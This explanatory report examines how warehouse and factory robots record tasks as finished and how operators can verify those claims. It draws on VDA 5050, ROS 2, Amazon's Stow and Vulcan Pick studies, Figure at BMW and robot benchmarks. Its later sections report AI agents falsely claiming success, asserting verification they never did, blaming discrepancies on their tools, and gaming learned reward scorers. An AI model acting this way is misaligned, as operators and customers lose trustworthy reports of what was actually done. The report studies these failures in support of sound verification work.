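# Independent verification of robot task completion in warehouses and factories

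## How a robot's task comes to be recorded as done

Warehouses and factories use robots to carry pallets, pick goods from shelves, fit parts and tighten bolts. When a robot reaches the end of a task, it or the software that runs it sends a message with a status such as "finished". Other computers respond to this message, called a completion claim, by changing a stock figure, starting the next job or sending an invoice. A robot can report a task as finished without having achieved the required result, which is a false completion claim. Independent verification means checking the claim against what physically happened, using an instrument, a model or a person that neither the robot nor its vendor controls. The vendor is the organisation that makes, supplies or remotely maintains the robot, and the operator is the organisation that runs the site and uses the robot.

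Before anyone can check a claim, they have to know which program wrote it and what set that program off.

### One pick, from order to stock record

In a hypothetical example, a shop has ordered a case of door hinges from a warehouse, where the case is in a plastic tote at rack position R-14.

The task starts in the warehouse management system, the database of what stock the site holds and where. The system creates a transport order to bring the tote from R-14 to packing station 3. It relies on the entry made the day the tote went onto the shelf, and no sensor or person checks that the tote is still there before the system issues the order.

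Next comes fleet control, the software that divides work among the robots and keeps them out of each other's way. It chooses a robot and turns the order into a route with two actions, a pick at the rack and a drop at the station. It also writes its own record, with an order number, a robot number and a time, but it cannot observe the tote either.

The robot then drives to the rack and raises its forks, which is the first point at which a sensor could detect the tote. A light barrier or weight sensor can detect that something is on the forks, and a barcode reader can identify the tote. Some robots may have none of these and rely on the height of the lift. Whatever the equipment, the robot's controller (the onboard computer that drives the motors and reads the sensors) writes the status. It usually also keeps a time-stamped log of its own commands, readings and states.

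The status goes back to fleet control, which sends a message to the warehouse management system. In response to that message, the system changes the tote's location in the stock record from R-14 to station 3. If a packer opens the tote a few minutes later and scans the case, they will be the first person to look at the hinges themselves, since the robot's sensors observed the tote at best. If the robot had taken the tote to a different rack, it might have gone unopened for weeks.

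The number of programs in this chain varies considerably between sites, and some sites buy the fleet control and stock systems as one product.

### VDA 5050: what makes an action "finished"

The messages between robot and fleet control can follow VDA 5050, an open interface from the German industry associations for cars (VDA) and mechanical engineering (VDMA). VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) is version 3.0.0, and VDA (2026) announced its release on 20 April. The interface is voluntary, but attractive because it lets one fleet control run robots of several makes.

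An order under VDA 5050 is a list of nodes (places) and edges (the paths between them), with actions such as pick and drop attached. The robot publishes a state message whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The message gives each action one of seven statuses. An action is WAITING until the robot reaches the right place, INITIALIZING while the robot prepares (raising a fork, say), then RUNNING. It can also be PAUSED, or RETRIABLE if it failed but may be retried. It ends as FINISHED or FAILED.

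For a pick, FINISHED means that the load has entered the robot and the robot reports its new load state. For a drop, it means that the load has left the robot, but the condition does not mention where the load came to rest. A pick fails if, for example, the station is empty, and a drop fails if the station is occupied. A separate rule covers the robot's location. The robot's own software determines when it has reached a node, provided that its position and heading are within a tolerance for that node.

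VDA lets the vendor decide how the robot senses any of this. The definition of a finished pick names no sensor. The list of loads in the state message is optional, and a robot that cannot tell whether it is carrying anything leaves the list out. The load's identity is also optional, for robots that cannot read one. Two robots in a mixed fleet can therefore send the same FINISHED, one after weighing the tote and reading its barcode, the other on much weaker evidence. The interface is partly intended to allow this freedom. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from KIT IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical development, explains that VDA 5050 standardises the content of orders and feedback while manufacturers can still use proprietary capabilities.

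A person can also bring an action to FINISHED. VDA's examples of status changes include one from RETRIABLE to FINISHED, explained as "fixed by operator via external input", where "operator" means a worker on the floor, not the organisation. If a tote jams and a worker pushes it onto the forks and presses a button, the pick can end with the same status as one that needed no help. The worker's action is an intervention, meaning any human action that helps, corrects or remotely drives the robot during a task. Another predefined action, waitForTrigger, makes the robot wait for a signal, such as a button press after manual loading, and finishes when the signal comes.

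Earlier state messages may still show the intervention. One reported the RETRIABLE status, and a separate field gives the robot's operating mode, which is INTERVENED while a person may be steering the robot or working its handling gear. But the robot sends state messages without confirmation of receipt, and it clears its list of action statuses when it accepts the next order, so anyone who wants the history has to store the messages as they arrive.

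Two more gaps affect anyone who later reads these records. First, the state message has no field that marks the whole order as complete. A robot counts as idle once no nodes or edges remain and every action is either FINISHED or FAILED, so fleet control has to determine from the individual actions whether the order succeeded. Second, the interface ends at fleet control. It does not cover connections to other IT systems, acceptance procedures or the division of responsibility between the companies involved, so each site decides how the stock record is changed.

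### ROS 2: a status that the developer's code sets

Developers may write a robot's software with ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open-source framework. ROS 2 handles work that takes some time, such as driving somewhere or grasping an object, as an action. In the design described by Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019), a program called the action client sends a goal to another program, the action server, which does the work, sends feedback along the way and returns a result at the end. Their example is a dishwashing robot whose feedback includes a percentage and whose result is the total number of dishes cleaned. The server's developer defines what the result contains and writes the code that fills it in, and the design allows an empty result.

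The result comes with one of three final statuses. ROS 2's *GoalStatus* defines "succeeded" to mean that the server achieved the goal, "canceled" to mean that the goal ended after a client's request, and "aborted" to mean that the server ended the goal without such a request.

In ROS 2, a goal is recorded as succeeded when the developer's function calls succeed() on it, as the official tutorial, *Writing an action server and client (Python)*, shows. If the function ends without setting a status, ROS 2 assumes "aborted", so forgetting the call produces a failure. The tutorial's server is meant to compute a series of numbers. In an early teaching step, the function calls succeed() before it computes anything, and the goal finishes as SUCCEEDED with no numbers in the result. The tutorial adds the computation straight afterwards, but the example shows that ROS 2 passes on the status without testing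 it. A developer writing a grasping server could place the call after the fingers stop moving, after a force sensor passes some threshold, or after a camera check, and the client would receive the same value each time.

The two vocabularies do not line up exactly:

| What happened | VDA 5050 action | ROS 2 goal |
|---|---|---|
| The software registers the result it was waiting for | FINISHED | SUCCEEDED |
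| The robot gives up | FAILED, or RETRIABLE if it may try again | ABORTED |
| Someone calls the task off | FAILED, unless the action cannot stop midway and runs to its own end | CANCELED |
| A person puts a failed attempt right | FINISHED is possible | No separate status; the outcome depends on the server's code |

If a robot uses ROS 2 internally and VDA 5050 to communicate with the fleet controller, the vendor has to write a translation between them. The translation loses some detail, because VDA 5050 has no separate status for a cancelled action. A ROS 2 result is also not a permanent record. In the design Biggs and colleagues describe, the server keeps the result for a time that the developer can configure, down to zero.

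### The same chain in a factory

In another invented example, a robot arm in a factory carries an electric tightening tool to a car door. The work cell's controller sends a start signal, and the tool turns a bolt until its torque sensor reads the target value. The tool then checks that the bolt turned through roughly the expected angle and returns "OK". The controller forwards this result to the manufacturing execution system (the factory's counterpart to the warehouse database), which stores it under the door's serial number.

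When the robot tightens a fastener, an instrument has been in contact with the work, which is not certain with the tote. But that instrument is part of the tool that did the tightening, and the "OK" refers to torque and angle at that tool. If the robot were pressing a plug into a socket, the equivalent measurements would be force and depth of travel.

### Programs, policies and language-model agents

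This section has so far described the robot as a machine whose software sets a status at a definite point. How the robot reaches that point depends on what controls it.

An engineer writes the movements of a fixed-program robot in advance, and an instruction near the end of the program reports the task as done. The engineer may have set a condition for running that instruction, for instance that a sensor in the gripper must be on. Anyone with access to the program can see what the robot checked before it reported the task as done.

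A learned policy is harder to interpret. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, describes such a policy as a mapping from situations to actions that a model learns from demonstrations. The policy takes in the current camera image, produces the next stretch of movement, and repeats. This loop does not have to include a signal that the task is done. The policy may use information about whether the gripper holds the object, but it does not have to expose that information in a form another program can read. Without such a signal, the claim that the task is done has to come from a time limit, a separate detector, a person watching, or an additional output of the model.

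Quartey uses the last of these methods. The robot skills in his research generate movements together with predictions of the conditions those movements should bring about, such as the robot holding a book. Planning software uses the predictions to choose the next skill or to try again. He needs the predictions because a command to close the gripper is not enough evidence that the gripper holds anything. He describes them as predictions rather than independent measurements of success.

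A language-model agent works one level up, reading an instruction in ordinary language and either selecting skills to run or writing a short program that calls them. Quartey gives a research example of each. SayCan combines a language model's scores for the available skills with learned estimates of whether each is currently feasible, and Code as Policies has the model write the program. In a system like this, the agent may receive the skills' statuses as text, perhaps with a picture, and generate its closing statement from them, in which case its completion claim summarizes the skills' completion claims.

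The record of completion also depends on how the agent interprets the request. A robot asked for the red book on the table may find several, and Quartey points out that software can recognise the category correctly and still select the wrong book. Every skill in the sequence could then succeed with that book.

One machine can combine all of these methods. A language-model agent might call a learned grasping skill that runs inside a ROS 2 action server, on a base that docks by a fixed program. A single "finished" status in the operator's database may have passed through all of these components.

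### Who needs to know what

The operator needs to know whether its stock or production record matches the actual stock or parts, and how much human help the robots needed. The vendor needs to know where its robots fail so that it can repair and improve them. It also has a commercial interest in a high reported success rate.

The customer, meaning whoever receives the goods or pays the operator to handle them, cares about particular items. A good average across the fleet doesn't help a shop that is still waiting for hinges. A regulator, such as a workplace safety authority, may get involved only after an incident. It then needs to reconstruct what the robot did, what its software reported, and whether a person was driving it at the time.

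Nieves (2026), in *It's Time for the Robotics Industry to "Prove it"*, argues that many buyers signed contracts based on demonstrations and pilots. He wants them to demand production data from a full peak season and from a vendor's whole installed base, including the sites where things went badly. He lists five measures: uptime, cycle time, time between failures, time to repair, and process capability, which is how consistently the output stays within specification. The first four describe whether the machine keeps running and how fast, so only process capability bears directly on whether the work was done correctly.

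Nieves also says that the most reliable installations plan from the start for people to handle exceptions, such as dented cartons and misaligned labels. He runs a robot vendor and gives no figures, so this is an informed opinion. If he is right, interventions are a normal part of warehouse work, and all four parties have a reason to ask whether the robot or a person finished a given task.

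## Deciding what counts as a completed task

A pick can be marked "finished" whether the robot completed it alone or a worker had to rescue it. Before anyone can check such a claim, they have to choose an end-state condition and a rule for which tasks go into the total. An end-state condition is a statement about the physical world that must be true for the task to count as completed. Either choice can change the success rate considerably without any change in the robot.

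### From "stow the item" to a condition

"Stow the item" is too vague for scoring a robot, though it is clear enough for a warehouse worker who knows what the site expects. Suppose a robot pushes a boxed toy into a shelf bin and a paperback falls out onto the floor. At the next shelf, the toy goes in but sticks out by three centimetres. At a third, it goes in only after a worker has moved the other items aside. Two scorers could both read the instruction correctly, yet one could pass all three results and the other could fail all three.

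The solution is to settle each possible disagreement in advance. The condition below is a hypothetical example for fabric shelves with an elastic band across each bin.

| What to settle | Condition for "stow the item" (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Object | The unit that the worker scanned at the entry conveyor, not another copy of the same product |
| Quantity | One unit |
| Place | Inside the bin that the stock record gives for it |
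| Tolerance | No part of the unit sticks out past the front edge of the bin, and the band lies across the opening |
| Damage | No tear, open flap or crushed corner that is absent from the entry photograph |
| Time limit | In the bin within 60 seconds of the robot gripping it, and still there when the shelf reaches its next stop |
| Side effects | Every other unit on the shelf is still in its bin and undamaged, and nothing has fallen to the floor |
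| Permitted interventions | A worker may load the conveyor. Between grip and release, nobody touches the items or the robot, or drives it remotely |

The tolerance row replaces "properly inside", which people could judge differently, with an edge that anyone can check with a ruler. The time limit has two parts because an item can be in place when the robot lets go but fall out once the shelf moves.

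A photograph of the bin cannot show whether somebody helped the robot, so the scorer also needs a record of human interventions. It is usually better to judge the physical result and the help separately, then combine the two verdicts. Otherwise a "fail" could mean either that a toy ended up on the floor or that it reached the right bin after a worker nudged it.

The condition for completion should also leave out the robot's own signals, because a signal such as "gripper opened" doesn't show where the item ended up. VDA 5050 has this weakness, since its definition of a finished drop requires only that the load has left the robot.

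An operator can test the wording of a completion criterion by having two people who have never seen the robot use it to score the same forty or so results separately. Some of those results should be deliberately bad, because if nearly all of them are good, the scorers could agree simply by passing everything without looking. Wherever the scorers disagree, the wording needs more work. A few cases will stay undecidable, perhaps because the band hides the item in the photograph. Scorers should mark these "undetermined", and the operator should count them separately. Otherwise each scorer will decide them by habit.

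How strict to make the standard is a business decision. A site that sells gift boxes may reject a crushed corner that a site selling spare parts would ignore. To get a meaningful success rate, the operator needs to settle the wording of the standard before counting starts.

### Amazon's Stow study

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that does roughly this job in a large warehouse. One manipulator pulls the elastic bands aside. A second holds the item between two small conveyor belts, pushes the bin's contents over with a thin aluminium plank if it needs room, and feeds the item into the gap. The system had performed more than 500,000 stows, and the researchers analysed the most recent 100,000 attempts.

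| Outcome | Definition | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The item is in the bin correctly, with nothing damaged and nothing on the floor | 85,859 (85.86%) |
| Unproductive | The item did not go in, but the robot kept hold of it and can return it for another attempt | 9,311 (9.31%) |
| Defect: fall | The item, or one already on the shelf, fell to the floor | 3,767 (3.77%) |
| Defect: damage | The robot damaged the item or one already on the shelf | 244 (0.24%) |
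| Defect: other | Anything else that needs putting right, such as an overhanging item or a band that did not close | 819 (0.82%) |

The defects total 4,830, or 4.83% of attempts. These definitions cover side effects well, since a stow that knocks out a neighbouring item counts as a defect even if the new item is in place. The last category, which Hudson and colleagues call a subjective catchall, is looser and holds more than three times as many cases as the damage category.

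Item-tracking software automatically labelled the unproductive attempts and the falls, and human annotators, who also make errors, validated every outcome. The annotators mattered most for damage and "other", which had no automatic label. These two categories cover 1,063 attempts, most of which would probably have counted as successes on item tracking alone. The published counts include the annotators' corrections, so they do not show how often a person overruled the software.

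Amazon is both vendor and operator here, so the study is not an independent measurement. It is still unusually informative because readers can use its definitions and raw counts to recalculate the rate in other ways.

One way is to count items rather than attempts. An item from an unproductive attempt goes back to a storage rack and gets another chance, so 85.86% understates the share of items that the robot eventually puts away. If every such item kept getting attempts at the same odds until it either reached a bin properly or ended in a defect, about 94.7% of items would reach a bin properly and the defect rate would rise to about 5.3%. The assumption of constant odds is doubtful, since an item that failed once may be awkward to handle.

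The success rate also depends on which attempts the robot makes. It succeeded 90.72% of the time when placing an item into space that was already free, but only 66.67% of the time when it first had to sweep other items aside. Amazon could therefore raise the overall rate by almost five points by forbidding sweeps, but the shelves would be less full. The planning software is designed to allow some risky attempts, because a failed one usually wastes only seconds. Hudson and colleagues expect even a mature version to make some unproductive attempts, though nearer 3% than 9%.

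People also affect the rate before the robot starts. A worker checks each incoming item for existing damage and excludes ineligible items, such as liquids. The system was designed to stow 80% of the items in the warehouse, so the published rate is little evidence of how it would handle the rest. The outcome counts also have no row for interventions such as clearing a jam or restarting a subsystem, although the researchers say the system must avoid these.

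### Vulcan Pick and the choice of denominator

The reverse job is taking a requested item out of a crowded bin. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes an Amazon system that did this at one station in a working warehouse for about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025. The system handled more than 12,000 requests, but the detailed counts cover only January to March 2025.

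Park and colleagues report a headline success rate of 90.9%. BTW Media, a secondary source, puts successful extractions at about 71.5% of the requests assigned to the station. That matches the counts Park and colleagues published, which show 4,690 successes out of 6,561 assigned requests.

The gap comes from requests that never reached an extraction attempt. A system failure stopped 41 of the 6,561 requests. The robot found no plan for opening the elastic bands in 24 cases, and tried but failed to open them in another 93. In 1,246 cases the bands were open but the software found no sufficiently safe way to pick the item, so the system passed those requests to people at manual stations. That left 5,157 extraction attempts, of which 467 failed.

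A further choice concerns corrections during the attempt. A camera on the arm follows the item, so the robot can try again if the suction cup slips, or put things back if it is pulling a neighbour along. These corrections raised the successes from 4,447 to 4,690. The same three months therefore support at least four success rates:

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded without correction | 4,447 of 5,157 | 86.2% |
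| Attempts that succeeded, corrections included | 4,690 of 5,157 | 90.9% |
| Assigned requests that succeeded without correction | 4,447 of 6,561 | 67.8% |
| Assigned requests that succeeded, corrections included | 4,690 of 6,561 | 71.5% |

The 6,561 requests are not the whole demand, because before the system assigns a request, other software examines photographs of the bins and sends unsuitable items straight to manual stations. This filter reduced the share of requests for which planning failed from more than 60% to below 20%. An operator who looked only at assigned requests would see a great improvement, but much of it would be due to the robot no longer receiving the hard cases. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80% of customer requests, but they give no measured rate for total demand. As an illustration, if the filter let through exactly 80%, the robot would complete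 about 57% of all requests.

Any of these percentages can be reported honestly. BTW Media seems right to argue that an engineer needs the rate per attempt, to see whether a chosen action works, while an operator needs the rate per assigned request, to see how much work the station takes over. A low rate per request is not entirely bad, because a refusal means a trip to another station, whereas a reckless attempt could break the item.

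The end-state condition also affects the success rate here. The failures include 121 "multi picks", in which extra items came out of the bin, often because the target item dragged them along. A condition that mentioned only the target item could have counted these as successes, raising the rate per attempt to as much as 93.3%. The task also ends earlier than a customer might assume. An extraction succeeds when the right item lands safely on a conveyor, and a second robot then moves it into the container for packing. Park and colleagues concentrated on the first step because they considered the second less risky, so the 90.9% rate covers only extraction, not placement in the container.

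The two Amazon robots can't be fairly ranked by their headline rates, because the two studies count attempts differently. In the Stow study, returning an item to the rack counts as an unproductive attempt, and the next try with that item is a new attempt. In the Vulcan Pick study, a second try with the suction cup counts as part of the same attempt. Both sets of figures also date from early 2025 or before, and the systems may well have changed since.

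### Retries, refusals and human help

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the completion rate calculated from the same results. A vendor's robots receive 1,000 tasks in a week and skip 100. Of the 900 they attempt, they complete 780 on the first try and 60 more after automatic retries. A remote driver, watching through the robots' cameras, finishes another 25. Workers on the floor step in to help with 20 more, for instance by pushing a jammed tote into place, and the remaining 15 fail.

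The vendor can truthfully say that 98.3% of attempted tasks (885 of 900) ended with the goods in the right place. The operator wants to know how much work the robots did alone, which was 840 of 1,000 tasks, or 84%. Without retries, that figure is 78%.

Retries deserve credit if the robot makes them unaided and they do no harm, but they take time, and each one is another chance to drop something. Any success rate per attempt leaves out skipped tasks, which gives a vendor an incentive to let the robot skip more. Remote driving is harder to notice. Even a perfect inspection of the bin would pass the task, because the item is there, and the site operator may never see the person who controlled the robot. When someone rescues a robot on the floor, at least one worker there knows about it, but may be too busy to write it down.

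For these reasons a percentage on its own is close to useless. A vendor should report at least these counts, for a stated site and period and against a written end-state condition:

1. Tasks of this type that the site had to do, including those it never offered to the robot.
2. Tasks assigned to the robot.
3. Tasks it refused or skipped, by reason.
4. Tasks it attempted, and the total number of attempts.
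5. Tasks completed at the first attempt without help.
6. Tasks completed after automatic retries without help.
7. Tasks completed with help, with remote driving and hands-on help listed separately, and the minutes people spent.
8. Tasks not completed, with harmless failures separate from drops, wrong items and damage.
9. Tasks whose result nobody could determine.
10. False completion claims, judged against the written condition.

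BTW Media suggests a similar list for Amazon's robots and adds recovery time and the total cost per correct order. These two measures are more useful for deciding whether to buy a robot than for judging whether a task was completed.

Every assigned task belongs in exactly one of lines 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so those lines should add up to the number of tasks assigned. If the total is lower, tasks are missing. The Vulcan Pick counts pass a similar check, since the five reasons for not extracting an item account for all 1,871 requests that did not succeed. Raw counts also let a reader calculate a confidence interval, the range in which the true rate plausibly lies.

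False completion claims overlap with the other categories, and a vendor cannot count them from its own log because someone has to compare the robot's message with the physical result for each task. Vulcan Pick sends a success or failure message to the warehouse software for each request, and people annotated each attempt. Amazon therefore probably had the data to make this comparison, but the published counts do not include it.

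### Figure's humanoid robots at BMW

BMW has tried humanoid robots from the start-up Figure AI at its car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The project has received much publicity but produced few counts of this kind. The two companies announced a commercial agreement in January 2024. After a trial that year, BMW Group said it had no Figure robots at the plant and no definite timetable for bringing any in.

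In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, that a single robot was working at any given time, practising how to pick up and place parts outside production hours. Sometime in March the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing one task. The spokesperson would not say whether the plant had several robots taking turns.

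Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions before he published. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) reports that the company later objected so strongly to at least one report about the BMW work that Adcock publicly threatened to sue the publication. The argument was largely about words such as "fleet" and "end-to-end", which have no fixed meaning. A count of robots, hours and completed tasks would have settled most of it.

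Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published when the project ended, describes an eleven-month deployment with ten-hour weekday shifts, more than 1,250 hours of runtime and more than 90,000 parts loaded. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. "Contributed to" is a weak claim about each car because it doesn't specify how much of the work the robot did or how well.

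The same account sets out three measures. A full cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. All three parts should be correctly placed, to within 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles per shift. No one should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift. Counting a cycle only if all three parts are right is stricter than counting parts individually, because a robot that placed 99% of parts correctly would get all three right in only about 97% of cycles, if its errors were independent.

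The intervention measure excludes some human help. If a worker straightened a part in the fixture while the robot kept running, that help would not count, because the worker would not have paused or reset anything. It is unclear whether driving the robot remotely would count.

The larger problem is that all of these are targets. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure had not shared data on how well the robots met them. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, so 1,250 hours of runtime average about 150 seconds per cycle, well above the target of 84. The robot may still have met the target, since the runtime could include waiting for the line or practice runs. Figure would have to publish cycle times to show whether it did.

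BMW is best placed to check the vendor's account but has mostly repeated it. Torka's February 2026 press release for BMW, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, gave the same totals, but over ten months rather than eleven, and called the pilot successful. It did not include a success rate or the number of failed placements or interventions. BMW says it judges robot suppliers against defined criteria at several stages, so it may well have better data than it has published.

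The blog post *Figure 03 at BMW* (Nestler, 2026) reports one of the targets, a 99% success rate, as a result the robot achieved. It also credits that result to Figure 03, the successor to the robot that did the work. A buyer who relied on the post would be citing a measurement that neither Figure nor BMW has claimed to have made.

Figure 03 has since started a different job at the plant, sorting loose parts into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration of a logistics workflow and gives no counts. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* announced the project for BMW in June 2026, also without performance figures. A BMW spokesperson told the trade publication Automotive Logistics, for its article *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, that the present aim is to validate the application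 and gather operational experience. None of these accounts cites a measurement by an outside body.

A short end-state condition for the new task would be that every slot of the trolley holds the right part, undamaged, when the transport vehicle collects it. Somebody at the assembly line will notice if a part is wrong, so without installing new equipment, BMW could publish how many trolleys were faulty and how many a person had to correct first.

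## Why the robot's own log is weak evidence

Once an operator has written an end-state condition, the easiest way to score tasks against it is to read the robot's log, which covers every task and takes almost no effort to collect. But the log usually comes from the same software and sensors that carried out the task, so a fault that spoiled the task may also have made the log wrong. Most of the ways this can happen involve no dishonesty. Someone altering a log afterwards is a separate problem.

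### A command is not a result

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while control room instruments showed it as closed, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* from the industry body NEI. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator for the valve among the root causes and adds that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for one.

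If the robot's software writes "gripper opened" when it sends the command, the entry doesn't show that the gripper actually opened. Even a measured finger position doesn't show where the carton is. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a benchmark run in which a robot had to pick up and place a ball. The gripper came within 2.8 millimetres of the point where the software had told it to hover, but four later checks found that it was not holding the ball, which had shifted. A record of gripper positions alone would look nearly perfect. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which a humanoid robot received a correct command to walk to a seat at a round table but fell on the way.

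A robot can fail at its task even when every reading in its log is accurate. In August 2021 NASA's Perseverance rover first tried to collect a rock core on Mars. Its data confirmed that the drill had reached the full commanded depth of 7 centimetres, and later that the rover had sealed the sample tube and stored it. NASA's *Assessing Perseverance’s First Sample Attempt* says the team was elated until a volume measurement and an image indicated that the tube was empty. The engineers concluded that the unusual rock had probably crumbled into powder and small fragments that the tube could not retain. Each step had worked, but none of the readings about those steps measured whether the tube contained rock. Similarly, a warehouse robot could log that it had lifted, carried and lowered a tote without detecting that the tote was empty.

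### One sensor for both the action and the check

Suppose identical racks cause a mobile robot to calculate its position one bay too far to the left. It is sent to leave a tote at R-14 but leaves it at R-15. Its software then checks whether the robot is within tolerance of R-14. The check uses the same wrong position, so the robot passes and the log records the tote at R-14.

Repeating the check doesn't remove a fixed error. A measured position is the true position plus a fixed offset plus random noise. Averaging a hundred readings cuts the noise to about a tenth but leaves the offset unchanged. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that control robots, includes this problem in its simulated cameras. Each camera position has an error of 3 millimetres and 0.3 degrees that stays the same throughout a task. At a distance of one metre, the 0.3 degrees alone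 shifts a point by about 5 millimetres. The depth readings also have an error fixed for each viewpoint, so a second look from the same place repeats it.

A poor viewpoint can have the same effect as a faulty sensor. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra trying to hang mugs on pegs. In the robot's head camera image, one mug's handle overlapped a peg, and the model took this as evidence that the mug was hanging. It did not confirm that the peg passed through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. A side view could have shown whether the handle was on the peg.

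A second program does not provide an independent check if it reads the same faulty data as the first. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map, or with a pallet hidden from its sensors. The planning software proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and the motion controller accepts it because it relies on the same map. Neither program raises an alarm. The example comes from Or, who heads a company in this field, and concerns collisions rather than task completion, but a completion check that used the same map would fail for the same reason. A second instrument helps only to the extent that it avoids the errors of the first.

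### What the robot never detected

A log contains only what a sensor detected and a program recorded. If a robot's arm nudges a jar on the neighbouring shelf and the jar falls after the robot has driven away, the log may have no entry for it. The lack of a "dropped item" entry is useful evidence only if the robot's sensors would probably have detected the drop. The automatic labels in Amazon's Stow study, for instance, did not cover damage.

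*SOLE-R1* (2026) found that even models that watch video of a robot to score its progress make recurring mistakes, such as missing brief events and misjudging partly visible objects. In another of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra moved four eggs from a basket into a holder, withdrew the arm and reported that the eggs were still in place. The episode counted as a failure with partial credit.

A gap in the records does not prove that a hidden event occurred either. *RobotWorld* (2026), another benchmark, reports a run in which the system charged for 15 events of one kind but only 14 were visible. It treats the difference as a limitation of the accounting, not as evidence that the robot took an unrecorded action.

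### A learned system may claim success without looking

Unlike a fixed program, a language-model agent may write its final report without having checked anything. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tested agents on digital devices and found that they confused issuing an action or seeing a plausible screen with achieving the result. For example, they often checked that a file existed without opening it to check its contents. A robot agent would make the same kind of mistake if it took "pick succeeded" as proof that the hinges were in the tote.

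An agent's statement that it verified its work may be very weak evidence that the work was done correctly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 software tasks that one agent had failed. The agent wrote final reports for 35 of them, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks and blamed it on something else, such as a defect in its test program. These tasks involved no physical objects, so the numbers don't transfer to robots, although robots might also report failed work as verified.

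Sometimes an agent does check its work, but against its own reading of the instruction. *OpenRUA* (2026) classified 413 failed robot episodes, and one of its categories covers such failures, where the scoring rule needed a quantity or region that the instruction had not stated. An instruction might not say, for example, how far a drawer must travel to count as open. In the recorded demonstrations for one drawer task, the drawer ended between 127 and 160 millimetres out. Whoever wrote the instruction is partly to blame for such failures, which is another reason to have a written end-state condition.

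*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) suggests that agents report success after making no progress either because they misjudge the situation or because reporting success is their default way to end an episode, but its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a vendor trying to fix the problem, but the report is weak evidence for an operator in either case. Agents can also reach the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B did this in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, mostly because it kept moving around.

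### Training and payment can reward claims

Some robots learn by trial and error from a score. If a model assigns that score from video of the robot, training can reward behaviour that the model wrongly rates as successful. *SOLE-R1* reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini did the scoring, the robot found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The paper presents a rival scoring model, so its authors had an interest in the comparison. However, *RoboReward* (2026) gives an independent example of the kind of error that makes this possible. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to grasp a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but 2 out of 5 to another attempt in which the robot pulled the drawer open.

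Payment could have a similar effect without anyone meaning to deceive. A contract might pay the vendor for each pick with the status "finished". The robot weighs each load and rejects it if the weight is more than 5% off. This limit rejects too many good picks, so the vendor's engineers relax it to 15%. The change solves a real problem and increases the number of paid picks, but it also lets more totes with a missing item pass. This argument is based on incentives, not on a measured effect.

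### RUIBench: comparing claims with outcomes

Bai and colleagues compared robot-use interfaces, the sets of commands through which an agent controls a robot. Their data also show how often agents claim success after failing.

The 30 tasks fall into five groups, which test general knowledge (the Tower of Hanoi puzzle), copying an example (building a house of blocks from a picture), physical search (finding a fake coin with a balance), timing (Simon Says) and fine adjustment during contact (inserting a graphics card). Twenty-five tasks use one robot arm and five use two. The agents received colour and depth images and readings from the robot, but not the simulator's exact object positions.

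The interfaces cover six kinds of command, from joint angles up to whole skills such as "pick" and "place". With each kind, the agent either gives one action at a time or writes short programs that combine actions. A thirteenth interface lets the agent choose. Everything else about the robot stays the same.

The two main agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent attempted every task through every interface in five test versions, or "missions", for a total of 1,950 simulated episodes per agent. Bai and colleagues also tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, which succeeded in 1.9% of episodes before special training and 27.3% afterwards.

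An episode ends when the agent declares the task done, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. Reaching the goal does not end it, so the agent has to judge whether it has finished. A separate program then scores the episode from the simulator's record of the objects. An episode passes only if the goal state was reached, the agent followed the rules, such as lifting only one shell in a treasure hunt, and there were no physically implausible movements. The agent never sees the result. The score gives the researchers a reference result, which is the best available account of what happened. A warehouse would have to obtain one by measurement.

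The real trials used five of the tasks on one physical arm, with five layouts per task. With 13 interfaces and two agents, that makes 650 episodes. A person judged success by a written criterion.

| RUIBench result | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation, all 30 tasks and five missions | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Success in real trials, five tasks | 39.4% | 56.9% |
| Simulated episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
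| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |

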